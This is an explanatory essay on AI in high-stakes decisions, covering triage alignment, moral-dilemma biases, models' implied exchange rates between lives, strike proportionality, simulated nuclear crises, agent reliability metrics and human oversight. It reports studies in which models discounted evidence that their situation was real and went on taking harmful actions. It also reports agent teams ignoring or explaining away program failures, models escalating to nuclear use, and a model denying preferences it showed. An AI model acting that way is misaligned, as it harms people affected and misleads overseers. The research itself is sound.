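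In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues report how 64 military medical staff, mostly combat medics, reacted to such systems. They trusted a system more when its decisions resembled their own, but the correlation was only about 0.22, accounting for about 5% of the variation in trust. But when they had to delegate to either a system matched to them or an unadjusted one, they picked the matched system 85% of the time. Kitware gives 85% as the goal for the programme's second phase, which began in April 2025 and extends the work to cyber security.

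The attribute scores also predicted how people behaved in a freer virtual-reality exercise, which suggests that the scores measure real attributes. But the evaluation measured trust and delegation, not whether more patients would live. Because the medics were forced to choose, they also could not say that they trusted neither system.

A trusted medic's preferences can also be wrong. Under the First Geneva Convention, only urgent medical reasons can justify treating one patient before another, so a system that copied a medic's preference for treating his own unit first would break the law. Someone has to decide which medics a system should copy and which of their habits it should learn.

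### How models answer moral dilemmas

In the Moment sets a model's priorities deliberately. General-purpose models have moral tendencies that nobody chose, and researchers look for them by posing dilemmas. In *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, Takemoto (2024) asked GPT-4 and three other models whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Like most people, the models generally put humans before pets and more lives before fewer, but they tended to be more uncompromising. For example, if 70% of people would spare the larger group, a model might do so almost every time.

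Such results depend heavily on how the researcher presents the question. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers shifted when the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgements could not be upheld.

In the first study of *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) put 22 dilemmas to several models and to a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models were more altruistic than the people in dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good. In dilemmas that set a better overall outcome against a moral rule, such as a rule against killing, the models usually endorsed doing nothing, and did so more often than the people did. This tendency to favor inaction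 is called omission bias.

A second study, with 474 people, confirmed the omission bias and also found that most of the models tended to answer "no" however the researchers phrased the question. The human participants showed no such tendency. Suppose a medic's only oxygen cylinder is attached to a patient who will probably die, while another patient would probably live with it. A model with this bias could answer "no" both when the medic asks whether to move the cylinder and when the medic asks whether to leave it, giving opposite advice about the same two patients.

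Cheung and colleagues found both biases again in a third study, which used everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit and had 491 participants. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* notes that people showed neither bias on these dilemmas. A comparison of models with and without fine-tuning suggests that the biases come from the extra training that turns a language model into a chatbot. If so, developers may be able to reduce them.

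Omission bias may not be an error, since many doctors and philosophers think killing someone is worse than letting someone die. A cautious chatbot may also be useful to a person in distress. The bias towards answering "no" is harder to defend, because no moral theory makes the right treatment depend on whether the medic asks about giving it or withholding it.

### Exchange rates between lives

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to work out how much models value different lives. They showed a model two outcomes at a time, asked which it preferred and repeated this over many pairs, in both orders. They then fitted a utility, or numerical value, to each outcome. Each utility has an average μ and a spread σ, and the probability of preferring outcome *x* to outcome *y* is:

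P(x preferred to y) = Φ[(μ(x) − μ(y)) ÷ √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²)]

Φ converts the result into a probability, which is 0.5 when the averages are equal. If such a model predicts choices that were not used to fit it, the preferences follow a fairly consistent ranking. In the main experiment, which covered 23 AI models and 500 outcomes, the larger AI models were more consistent. The largest rarely showed circular preferences, such as choosing A over B, B over C and C over A.

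To compare lives, the researchers varied the number of people, *N*, and fitted a curve for each country:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

The exchange rate is the ratio between the numbers of lives at which two countries' curves give the same utility. Suppose *a* is the same for Japan and the United States, but Japan's *b* is higher by 2.3 × *a*. One Japanese life then has the same utility as ten American lives, because ln(10) ≈ 2.3. Mazeika and colleagues found a rate of roughly this size in GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. GPT-4o also ranked American lives below Chinese lives, and Chinese below Pakistani. They add that the model may deny having such preferences when asked directly.

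The curve is logarithmic, so going from 10 lives to 20 adds exactly as much utility as going from 1,000 to 2,000. A modest difference in how often a model picks one country can therefore become a tenfold exchange rate. The result is good evidence of a bias in these forced choices, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o would weigh lives ten to one in a hospital.

Later researchers disagree about how coherent such preferences are. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, reasoned that anyone who prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They turned 100 of the original statements into seven-step ladders, from worst to best, and compared every step with 30 other statements. For each pairing of a ladder with another statement, a model passed if its preference for the ladder statement never fell as that statement improved. GPT-5.4 passed 41% of the time when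 it answered without reasoning first and 59% when it reasoned. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better, at 54% and 74%.

The test is strict, since a drop from 50% to 48% at a single step counts as a failure. It also left out statements that could be strengthened only by changing a quantity, so it did not check how models weigh the number of lives. But the failures are too common to ignore. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) also reports inconsistencies on driving dilemmas, even when the wording and order of the options stay fixed. Its analysis suggests that random variation around one ranking does not fully explain them. If so, asking a model the same question many times and taking the majority answer may not produce a coherent ranking. If a model's preferences among three casualties are circular, which patient gets priority could depend on which two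 the software compares first.

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) found that seven models had stable rankings when choosing between saving lives of different nationalities, religions and animal species, and between policies. Utilities fitted to some of the choices predicted 94% of the others on average. The researchers then tested whether the models would work harder for outcomes they had ranked highly. Each model wrote essays, translations and other texts for an imaginary competition whose sponsor would fund either a high-ranked or a low-ranked outcome. Judges who did not know which was which preferred the text written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When a model was simply urged to do well, judges preferred the resulting text 76.8% of the time.

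This eases the concern that a model is secretly pursuing the survival of one nationality, but the bias could still affect triage, because software that compares two casualties makes the kind of forced choice in which it appears. A realistic case would also include wounds and vital signs, which might or might not outweigh nationality. A hospital would have to test that by changing only the patient's nationality and checking whether the order of treatment changed.

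### One strike, step by step

A military attack can require weighing lives against something other than lives. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) names a third duty besides distinction and proportionality, to take feasible precautions to protect civilians. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions sets out these duties.

Suppose a rocket launcher stands in a yard beside a bakery. It has been shelling a town, and a commander expects it to fire again this evening. Once the commander has verified that it is a working launcher and not a decoy, an analyst estimates the harm to civilians. The analyst draws two rings around the aim point and multiplies the number of people in each by their chance of dying:

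Expected deaths = (people in inner ring × chance of death there) + (people in outer ring × chance of death there)

A large bomb at noon would have 20 people in its inner ring, each with a 50% chance of dying, and 40 in its outer ring, each with a 10% chance. That gives 10 + 4 = 14 expected deaths. A small missile has smaller rings, with 6 and 10 people in them, so the same chances give 3 + 1 = 4 expected deaths.

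| Option | Chance of destroying the launcher | Expected civilian deaths if the attack goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Large bomb at noon | 95% | 14 |
| Small missile at noon | 90% | 4 |
| Small missile at noon, after a telephone warning | 30% | 1 |
| Small missile at 3 a.m. | 45% | 1 |

The duty to take precautions requires the commander to look for ways to reduce the harm. The large bomb is easy to reject, since 5 percentage points can hardly justify ten more deaths. The other options are harder to compare. A warning would empty the bakery, but the launcher's crew would hear of it and probably drive away. If the commander waited until 3 a.m., the street would be nearly deserted, but the launcher would have fired again and might have left.

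If the commander settles on the missile at noon, the attack must still be proportionate. The treaty counts only a concrete and direct military advantage. In symbols, the commander may attack only if:

H ≤ k × A

Here *H* is the expected harm, *A* is the advantage, and *k* is the harm that one unit of advantage can justify. Finally, the commander must keep watching and call off the attack if the facts change, for instance if a school bus stops outside the bakery.

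Software can do much of this work. It can calculate the blast radius, count people in a drone's video and compare hundreds of combinations of weapon, angle and time, more than a tired officer could. Its estimate of *H* will still be rough, because the video doesn't show who is inside the bakery. *A* is harder to estimate. If the launcher's next salvo would probably kill 12 people in the town, *H* and *A* can at least both be measured in lives. If the launcher is only guarding a bridge that the army wants to cross, the advantage may be a few hours gained, and there is no accepted way to convert hours into deaths.

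There is no agreed value for *k* either, and the treaty doesn't give one. Choosing it is harder than choosing how cautious a triage program should be. In triage, the same patient risks both a needless trip to hospital and dying at home. In the strike, the people in the bakery bear the harm while the attacking army gets the advantage, so the person setting *k* has an interest in setting it high.

An average can also hide a small chance of many deaths. If the yard contained stored explosives with a 1 in 50 chance of going off and killing 200 people, that risk alone would come to 4 expected deaths. A commander might accept a strike that would probably kill four people but refuse one with a small chance of killing 200, even though the formula gives both the same value.

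Developers cannot easily use past cases to train software to make this judgement. Lawyers generally ask whether a reasonable commander with the same information would have attacked, so the number of deaths does not by itself show whether a strike was lawful. A developer could use In the Moment's method and fit *k* to the decisions of trusted commanders. This would make the software's decisions more consistent, but it would not show civilians or a court that those commanders had chosen well.

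Autonomous weapons also make the timing harder. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) notes in its 2021 statement *Autonomous weapons* that the user of such a weapon does not choose the specific target or the precise time and place of the attack. A commander who sends out a drone to search for launchers does not know whether it will find one beside a bakery or in an empty field. The commander therefore has to judge every possible attack in advance, or restrict the search to places where even the worst possible attack would be acceptable. In his speech *We must decide what role we want human beings to play*, Maurer, then president of the ICRC, imagined a weapon that mistakes civilian buses for troop carriers and strikes every bus across a wide area because its user cannot switch it off.

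### Simulated nuclear crises

Models' judgement about force is easiest to study in simulated wars. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in a simulated crisis. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games. Every turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

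In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for limited use in a theatre of war. The one exception was a game in which GPT-5.2 played itself. In 76% of the games, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack on the other's homeland. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lesser step that a random accident in the simulation escalated to all-out war. In about 650 choices, no model made even a minimal concession, whereas Kennedy and Khrushchev both made concessions to end the Cuban missile crisis in 1962.

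The game's rules explain part of this. After each turn, the side that had escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a side that gained enough territory won outright. Using nuclear weapons against conventional forces brought a further advantage. The game imposed losses on both armies, but a model trying to win had a strong reason to escalate and almost none to concede. Human players might have done the same, since nobody dies in a game. The 95% figure therefore does not estimate how often these models would use nuclear weapons if a government put them in charge, which Payne notes no one proposes.

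Comparisons between games under the same rules are more useful. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Its win rate against the other models rose from 0% to 75%. Someone who tested it only without deadlines would have thought it restrained, perhaps even passive. There were few games, and those with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. Still, this is a good reason to test an AI military adviser under time pressure before trusting its restraint.

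In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in a calmer format, with no opponent to beat or territory to win. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and the models picked from a fixed list of actions. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of their answers, depending on the model. Nearly all of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose actual use most often, in 1.9% of its answers. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea.

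The two studies' results differ less than they seem to, because Payne counted games and Jensen and colleagues counted individual answers. Payne's games had about 31 choices each. If each choice carried an independent 1.9% chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use in a game would be 1 − 0.981^31, or about 45%. Repetition alone could account for a large part of Payne's figure. The rest may come from rules that reward escalation, from models responding to each other's moves or from differences between the models tested. Repetition also means that a model that almost never chooses nuclear use in single questions may still choose it at some point in a long crisis.

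### Whether skill could ever be enough

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, and the ICRC both object to letting machines choose which people to kill, however skilled the machines become. In a joint statement quoted in The Straits Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*, Guterres and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, called "the autonomous targeting of humans by machines" a moral red line.

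Part of the case against autonomous weapons concerns dignity. In Head Topics' *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons*, Laurent Gisel of the ICRC says that weapons aimed at people reduce human beings to data. Such a weapon kills a person because sensor readings match a stored description, without anyone having considered whether that person should die. Artillery crews seldom consider individuals either, which weakens the argument, although someone does choose to fire at a particular place and time. Anti-personnel mines are a closer parallel because they kill whoever steps on them, and most countries have banned them.

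The other part concerns responsibility. Yves Daccord, a former director-general of the ICRC, asked in Reuters' *Red Cross sounds alarm over use of 'killer robots' in future wars* who would be responsible if a machine malfunctioned. A court can try a soldier who deliberately shoots civilians, but if a machine shoots them, its programmers may not have foreseen it, the commander may not have intended it, and punishing the machine would be pointless. Governments could reduce this problem by holding the commander responsible for whatever the weapon does. That would be fairest when the commander could predict the weapon's behaviour, so more reliable weapons would weaken the argument from responsibility.

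Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that human soldiers set a poor standard. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, the best known of them, argues that a robot does not have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when a frightened soldier would shoot first, and that it would not kill out of revenge. His claim is about machines that engineers might build, and no public error rates show that existing weapons perform this way. Semafor mentions a philosopher who argues that robots would spare young people the moral burden of killing.

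The point about fear is a better argument for unmanned weapons than for autonomous ones. A pilot flying a drone from a distant base is not in danger either, and can also wait. The argument for autonomy is stronger where jamming cuts the radio link, or where soldiers on the ground need help faster than a remote pilot can give it. A lack of fear could also do harm. Payne suggests that models may use nuclear weapons readily in simulations partly because they lack the dread that helped restrain leaders in 1962.

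If machines did kill fewer civilians, each side's position would have an uncomfortable consequence. Suppose soldiers would mistakenly kill ten civilians in a campaign and machines only five. Someone who treats dignity as absolute must accept the five extra deaths so that a person makes every decision to kill, while someone who counts only deaths must let machines choose whom to kill as soon as they are even slightly more accurate. The ICRC's proposal avoids some of this difficulty because it would ban only unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people. An army could still use a predictable machine against missiles or, under strict limits, against a rocket launcher.

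At a review conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November 2026, the parties to the UN convention on conventional weapons agreed to spend two years developing an instrument on autonomous weapons, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and the agreement leaves open whether the rules will be binding.

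## Making the right decision every time

A system that recognises an emergency, weighs it sensibly and acts on it may still fail the next patient. ChatGPT Health, for example, sent most of the nearly identical ketoacidosis patients with blood tests to the emergency room but told five to wait. Its correct decisions for the others would not have protected a real patient among those five.

### How errors multiply

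Many decisions depend on a chain of smaller ones. An AI agent that handles a hospital admission might have to find the right record, read the allergy list, choose a drug, adjust the dose to the patient's weight and send the order to the right ward. Suppose each step succeeds with probability *r*, the steps are independent, and one mistake ruins the result. A chain of *H* steps then succeeds with probability:

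P(success) = r^H

At 99% per step, the agent gets through 100 steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.366).

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

If a hospital wants 99% of its 100-step admissions to be free of mistakes, it needs an agent that makes a mistake on at most about 1 step in 10,000.

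*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) compared this formula with the behaviour of nine models on four kinds of task, such as keeping track of account balances through a series of payments. In 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task, a curve of this form fitted the decline better than a straight line or a sudden drop did. The models were small or old by the standards of late 2026, so their scores are weak evidence of how well current systems perform.

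In one task, the agent had to follow a chain in which each link became visible only after it had inspected the one before. Qwen2.5-72B completed 87% of the 8-link chains. If its errors had been independent, it would have completed about 76% of the 16-link chains (0.87² ≈ 0.76), but it completed 13%. In the longer runs across Mittal's tasks, accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last, and agents rarely recovered from a first mistake. An agent that misreads a patient's weight will calculate every later dose from the wrong number. Shortening the agent's record of earlier steps, which companies often do to save money, made the decline steeper.

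An agent can also succeed more often than it would if its errors were independent, because the errors may be concentrated in some patients. If it never errs on the half of patients who are simple cases and errs on 2% of steps with the other half, it still averages 99% accuracy per step, but it completes 57% of 100-step admissions without error, compared with 37% if errors were independent. Catching mistakes helps even more. An agent that errs on 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine in ten of those errors before they do damage will succeed in about 90% of such admissions.

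Some systems get several chances to make a decision, instead of having to get every step in a chain right. If a car's camera misses a child in one frame, it can detect the child in the next, a fraction of a second later. If it had an independent 10% chance of missing the child in each frame, it would miss five in a row only once in 100,000 times. But consecutive frames show almost the same scene, so whatever hid the child in the first frame, such as a shadow, will probably hide the child in the second too.

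### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Developers often score coding models by pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds. This makes sense for programming, where a computer can test each attempt and discard the failures, but a triage nurse deciding whether to send a patient home gets only one attempt.

*τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced a stricter measure called pass^k, the chance that all *k* attempts succeed. If an agent tries a task *n* times and succeeds *c* times, the estimates for that task are:

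pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. Suppose an agent succeeds in 4 of 5 attempts at a task. There are C(5, 2) = 10 possible pairs of attempts, and both attempts succeeded in 6 of them, so pass^2 is 60%. Every pair includes at least one success, so pass@2 is 100%. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks.

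In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), AI agents attempted each of 507 business tasks 20 times. Kimi-K3 solved 94% of the tasks at least once but only 18% every time. Claude Opus 5 solved 48% every time, the highest share of any agent tested.

GPT-6 Astra's results on the same test were quite different from Kimi-K3's. It succeeded in 58% of single attempts and solved 47% of the tasks all 20 times, so about four in five of its successes came from tasks it solved every time. If it had had a 58% chance of success on every task, it would have solved only about 1 task in 50,000 all 20 times. Its actual results are more useful than that, because a buyer who can identify the reliably solved tasks in advance can give the agent only those.

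A hospital might try to reduce inconsistency by running a model three times and taking the majority answer. If each run has an independent 90% chance of being right, the majority is right about 97% of the time. But voting doesn't correct an error that the model repeats. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage analyses, found repeated errors when agents had to choose between different routes. On the tasks where the right choice was to divert, 11 of 13 agents did not get a single task right on all three attempts, and their failures tended to recur when they tried the same task again.

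For the same reason, agreement between runs is weak evidence that an answer is right. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), which tests medical judgements based on patient records, reports how often all of a system's attempts agree and then splits the figure in two:

Agreement = share always right + share always wrong in the same way

If a system gives the same answer every time for 90 of 100 patients, that consistency alone doesn't show whether it is right about all 90 or right about 70 and wrong about the other 20.

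A model that sometimes finds the right answer has the ability to do so, and further training may make it succeed more often. But *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) cautions that pass@k, which scores the best of k attempts, neither predicts nor limits how well a model will do after such training, so a high score does not guarantee a dependable product.

### The Princeton study

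In the broadest attempt to measure all this, Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University divided reliability into four dimensions, with twelve metrics in total. They drew on practice in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries.

| Dimension | What it asks | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent do the same thing when it repeats a task? | Outcome, types of action, order of actions, resources used |
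| Robustness | Does it cope when conditions change? | Technical faults, changed data formats, reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Does its confidence show when it will fail? | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score |
| Safety | How bad are its failures? | How often it breaks rules, how severe the violations are |

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 research tasks that require agents to browse the web and work with files. The researchers also used 26 airline service tasks from τ-bench, after dropping 24 others in which earlier researchers had found errors. Each agent attempted each task five times. Neither benchmark involves danger to life, and the serious failures are errors such as refunding the wrong amount or exposing a customer's data.

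For the consistency of outcomes, the score on each task depends on *p*, the share of attempts that succeeded:

Consistency = (2p − 1)²

An agent that succeeds in all five attempts scores 1 for outcome consistency. With four successes it scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36, and with three it scores 0.04. An agent that fails all five times also scores 1, because its results are perfectly consistent, so the metric has to be considered together with accuracy. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the least accurate agent is right 17% of the time and scores 0.80 for outcome consistency, while the most accurate is right 80% of the time and scores 0.85.

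The study's preprint had much lower consistency figures because of a mistake in this formula. The preprint used a variance estimate that was 25% too high for five attempts, which pushed the score below zero for any task where the attempts disagreed. The program then rounded the score up to zero, so an agent with four successes out of five got the same score as one with three. Readers pointed out the error, and the published version corrects it and also closes several loopholes through which agents could reach the GAIA answers, including copies of the test on the web.

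With these corrections, Rabanser and colleagues still conclude that two years of large gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced. Many agents did worse when someone reworded the instructions, though the newest ones improved modestly. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task and does not always use the same one.

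Several of their other findings weaken this conclusion. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. Most agents handle technical faults such as a failed connection almost perfectly, and the newest ones break far fewer rules. The near-perfect scores also affect the headline result, because robustness makes up a third of the overall reliability score and no agent on the tracker scores below 0.84 for it. That third had little room to improve, which explains part of the apparent stagnation.

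The evidence on discrimination is more worrying for life-and-death decisions. The agents rated their own confidence after each task, and discrimination measures whether they gave higher ratings to successes than to failures. The most accurate agent on the tracker has an AUROC of only 0.54, barely better than chance, and no agent scores above 0.75. If a hospital let the most accurate agent handle the cases it was confident about and passed the rest to a doctor, the doctor would get a nearly random selection of cases. But asking an agent to rate itself is only one way to get a confidence score, and a developer might find a better one.

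Rabanser and colleagues also respond to the objection that reliability needs no separate measurement because a capable enough model will be reliable anyway. They agree that a model with perfect accuracy would be consistent, since it would never fail, but reply that current agents are far from perfect. Their answer is convincing for the tasks they tested, though it doesn't settle whether reliability needs separate measurement on tasks so easy that models are almost always right.

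### Easy questions

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a benchmark from Google, tests whether AI models can get questions right every time. It has 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge. For one of them, the model has to look at a picture of coffee mugs and count those in the foreground with no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, so a model can't pass by getting only one version right.

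The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Each of those five got at least one answer right in every family of questions. But when a family counted only if the model succeeded consistently, the five models' average fell to 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently ranged from about 8 to 80 percentage points.

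Much of the fall among the best models comes from the multiplication described above. Four independent answers that are each 97% likely to be right will all be right about 89% of the time, so a drop to 86% can be explained without any special weakness in the models. The result is still evidence that the last few per cent of errors are real, and that they occur on tasks where a person would hardly expect any.

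However, Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and they preferred failures that would look absurd to people. The 3% error rate therefore applies to easy questions known to trip up AI, and the rate on ordinary easy questions is probably lower. But a triage desk can't choose its patients, and some will present the kind of easy case that AI gets wrong.

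Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Letting a model reason for longer helped far less with pictures than with text, presumably because reasoning can't recover a detail the model missed in the image. This is a good reason not to rely on a general-purpose model alone to interpret what a drone's camera shows. The benchmark did not test the narrow vision system in a driverless taxi, so the finding may not apply there.

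### Failing to register that the stakes are real

An agent may also behave inconsistently because it misjudges its situation. In September 2026, Anthropic reported on tests in which several of its models could affect the real world although their instructions described a simulation. The models tended to discount evidence that their surroundings were real. When Anthropic reran one test with clearer evidence, the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

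The evidence was not especially hard to read. When the researchers showed pieces of it to fresh copies of the same model, without the earlier steps of the task, the copies were much more likely to conclude that it came from a real system. Anthropic calls the original model's behavior biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue.

An agent should not wait for unambiguous evidence when a mistake could kill someone. If causing real harm is 100 times as bad as abandoning a harmless exercise, the agent should stop once the chance that the situation is real exceeds about 1%. Suppose a hospital runs a disaster drill on Monday and forgets to remove the word "exercise" from its message template. When a bus crashes on Thursday, the alert is still labeled "exercise". An agent sorting the casualties should treat them as real even if it thinks the alert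 is probably another drill.

Newer Claude models took harmful actions much less often when Anthropic recreated the situation, but still at rates Anthropic found concerning. However, the recreation really was a simulation, so a model that dismissed the danger was correct, and its behaviour may not show what it would do in a real situation.

### Teams of agents

Developers increasingly divide large tasks among several agents. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found that a team can be less careful than any of its members would be alone. They asked Claude models to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, and told the models that a missed case would be fatal. Either one agent did all the work, or a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents running on the same model.

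The agents' goals were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 a patient, but it was impossible to meet both. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Treating only 27 of those 28, the fewest that would reach 95%, and discharging everyone else would cost $144,500, or $1,445 a patient. So the agents had to decide how many missed cases to accept in order to save money.

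Programs built by teams of agents usually missed more sepsis cases than programs built by a single agent. With Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only 1 to 5 with two less capable models. The teams had in effect built programs that gave less weight to missed cases, although no agent had been asked to make that choice for the whole program.

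Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of this to diffusion of responsibility, psychologists' term for people's tendency to do less about a problem when others could deal with it. Agents in teams ran the finished program on real data less often, so they found fewer of its failures. When they did see that the program was missing patients, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to another agent. Each agent mostly kept to its assigned part of the program, which is normally what a developer wants.

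The researchers then tried different ways of organising the team, including a safety lead and a safety document. The safety lead was one programmer who was responsible for the whole program's safety and allowed to change anyone's work. In the safety document, the manager stated what the program had to achieve.

| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught, compared with the ordinary team | Share of the gain linked to testing, discovering and fixing failures |
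|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 points | 84% |
| Team with group chat | 12.5 points (could be chance) | 74% |
| Team with safety lead | 26.4 points | 76% |
| Team with safety document | 15.2 points | 6% |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 points | 62% |

The combination worked most reliably and, on average across the five models, did slightly better than a single agent. The document did not lead the team to test more, so it seems to have worked by making each agent more cautious about its own part. Having agents review each other's work did not close the gap, even when they were told to look for safety problems. Making one programmer responsible for the whole program's safety usually closed it, but telling every programmer that it was personally responsible did not.

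The last column of the table is weaker evidence than the middle one. Srinivasan and colleagues assigned the arrangements at random, so the arrangements caused the gains, but they only observed whether agents tested and fixed the program. They also relied on another Claude model to identify these behaviours in the transcripts. On a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, the same behaviours explained much less of the difference. All the models were Anthropic's, so other companies' agents may behave differently.

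The second task also reversed the order of the models. Mythos Preview's teams fell furthest behind a single agent on sepsis but had the smallest gap on news, at 3 points. A hospital that tested the model only alone, or as a team on a different task, would have had no warning that its sepsis program would miss so many patients.

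## Human supervision as a safeguard

The usual safeguard against an unreliable AI system is to have a person approve its decisions. For example, a nurse confirms the triage level it assigns, or an officer approves the target it selects. Whether this makes anyone safer depends on how many of the system's errors the person catches and how many of its correct decisions they overrule.

### The errors that remain

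Let *e* be the share of cases the machine gets wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the supervisor catches and corrects, and *w* the share of correct advice that the supervisor wrongly overrides. Then:

Remaining error rate = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

Suppose an attentive supervisor catches 80% of errors and overrides 2% of correct advice, while a hurried one catches 10% and overrides 1%.

| Errors per 1,000 cases | Machine wrong 10% of the time | Machine wrong 1% of the time |
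|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 100 | 10 |
| With attentive supervisor | 38 (20 missed, 18 wrong overrides) | 22 (2 missed, 20 wrong overrides) |
| With hurried supervisor | 99 (90 missed, 9 wrong overrides) | 19 (9 missed, 10 wrong overrides) |

The attentive supervisor removes more than 60% of the worse machine's errors, and the hurried one removes almost none. Both supervisors add errors when they oversee the better machine, because it makes few mistakes for them to catch and most of the advice they could overturn is good. A supervisor reduces the number of errors only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*w*, meaning that the supervisor corrects more errors than they introduce.

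The two kinds of error may not be equally bad. Suppose an officer can only veto attacks, all of the machine's errors are wrongful attacks, and a wrongful attack is ten times as bad as letting an army truck go. The better machine alone then has a weighted error total of 100 per 1,000 cases. The attentive officer cuts this to about 40, and the hurried one leaves it at about 100.

Human supervisors can also cause deaths by overriding a system's good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

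### Why people approve wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies. It can make a nurse accept a triage level that is plainly too low, or overlook a sick patient because no alarm sounded. *Trust or Verify?*, the protocol for a trial with physicians, lists time pressure, high patient volume and fatigue among the conditions that make it worse. A doctor may also feel less responsible for a decision that a machine has already made.

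Rare errors make supervision harder. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Weaker supervision can therefore offset part of an improvement in the machine. If a developer cuts the machine's error rate from 10% to 2%, but the supervisor catches 20% of errors instead of 80%, the share of cases with an uncaught error falls only from 2% to 1.6%.

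Advice that the supervisor cannot check is worse still, because then the only choice is whether to trust the machine.

Kahn and colleagues tested whether future officers are less prone to automation bias than civilians. They compared 236 US Army cadets at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age who had also attended university. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from its wings and tail. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers made the advice right or wrong at random.

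In the easier rounds, participants could see enough to check the AI's advice. When that advice was wrong, the public switched to the wrong answer an estimated 18% of the time and the cadets 8%. The cadets also switched more often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, as good supervisors should, while the public hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers.

Training may explain the difference, but so may timing, because the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. Wrong advice was also far more common in the experiment than it would be in a system an army had chosen to use, and this may have kept people alert.

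Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. This figure is probably too high. They counted advice as rejected whenever a participant did not switch answers, and their totals of 1,592 and 516 trials are about what one would expect if they included every easy round with AI advice. If so, many of the "rejections" came from people whose first answer was already correct.

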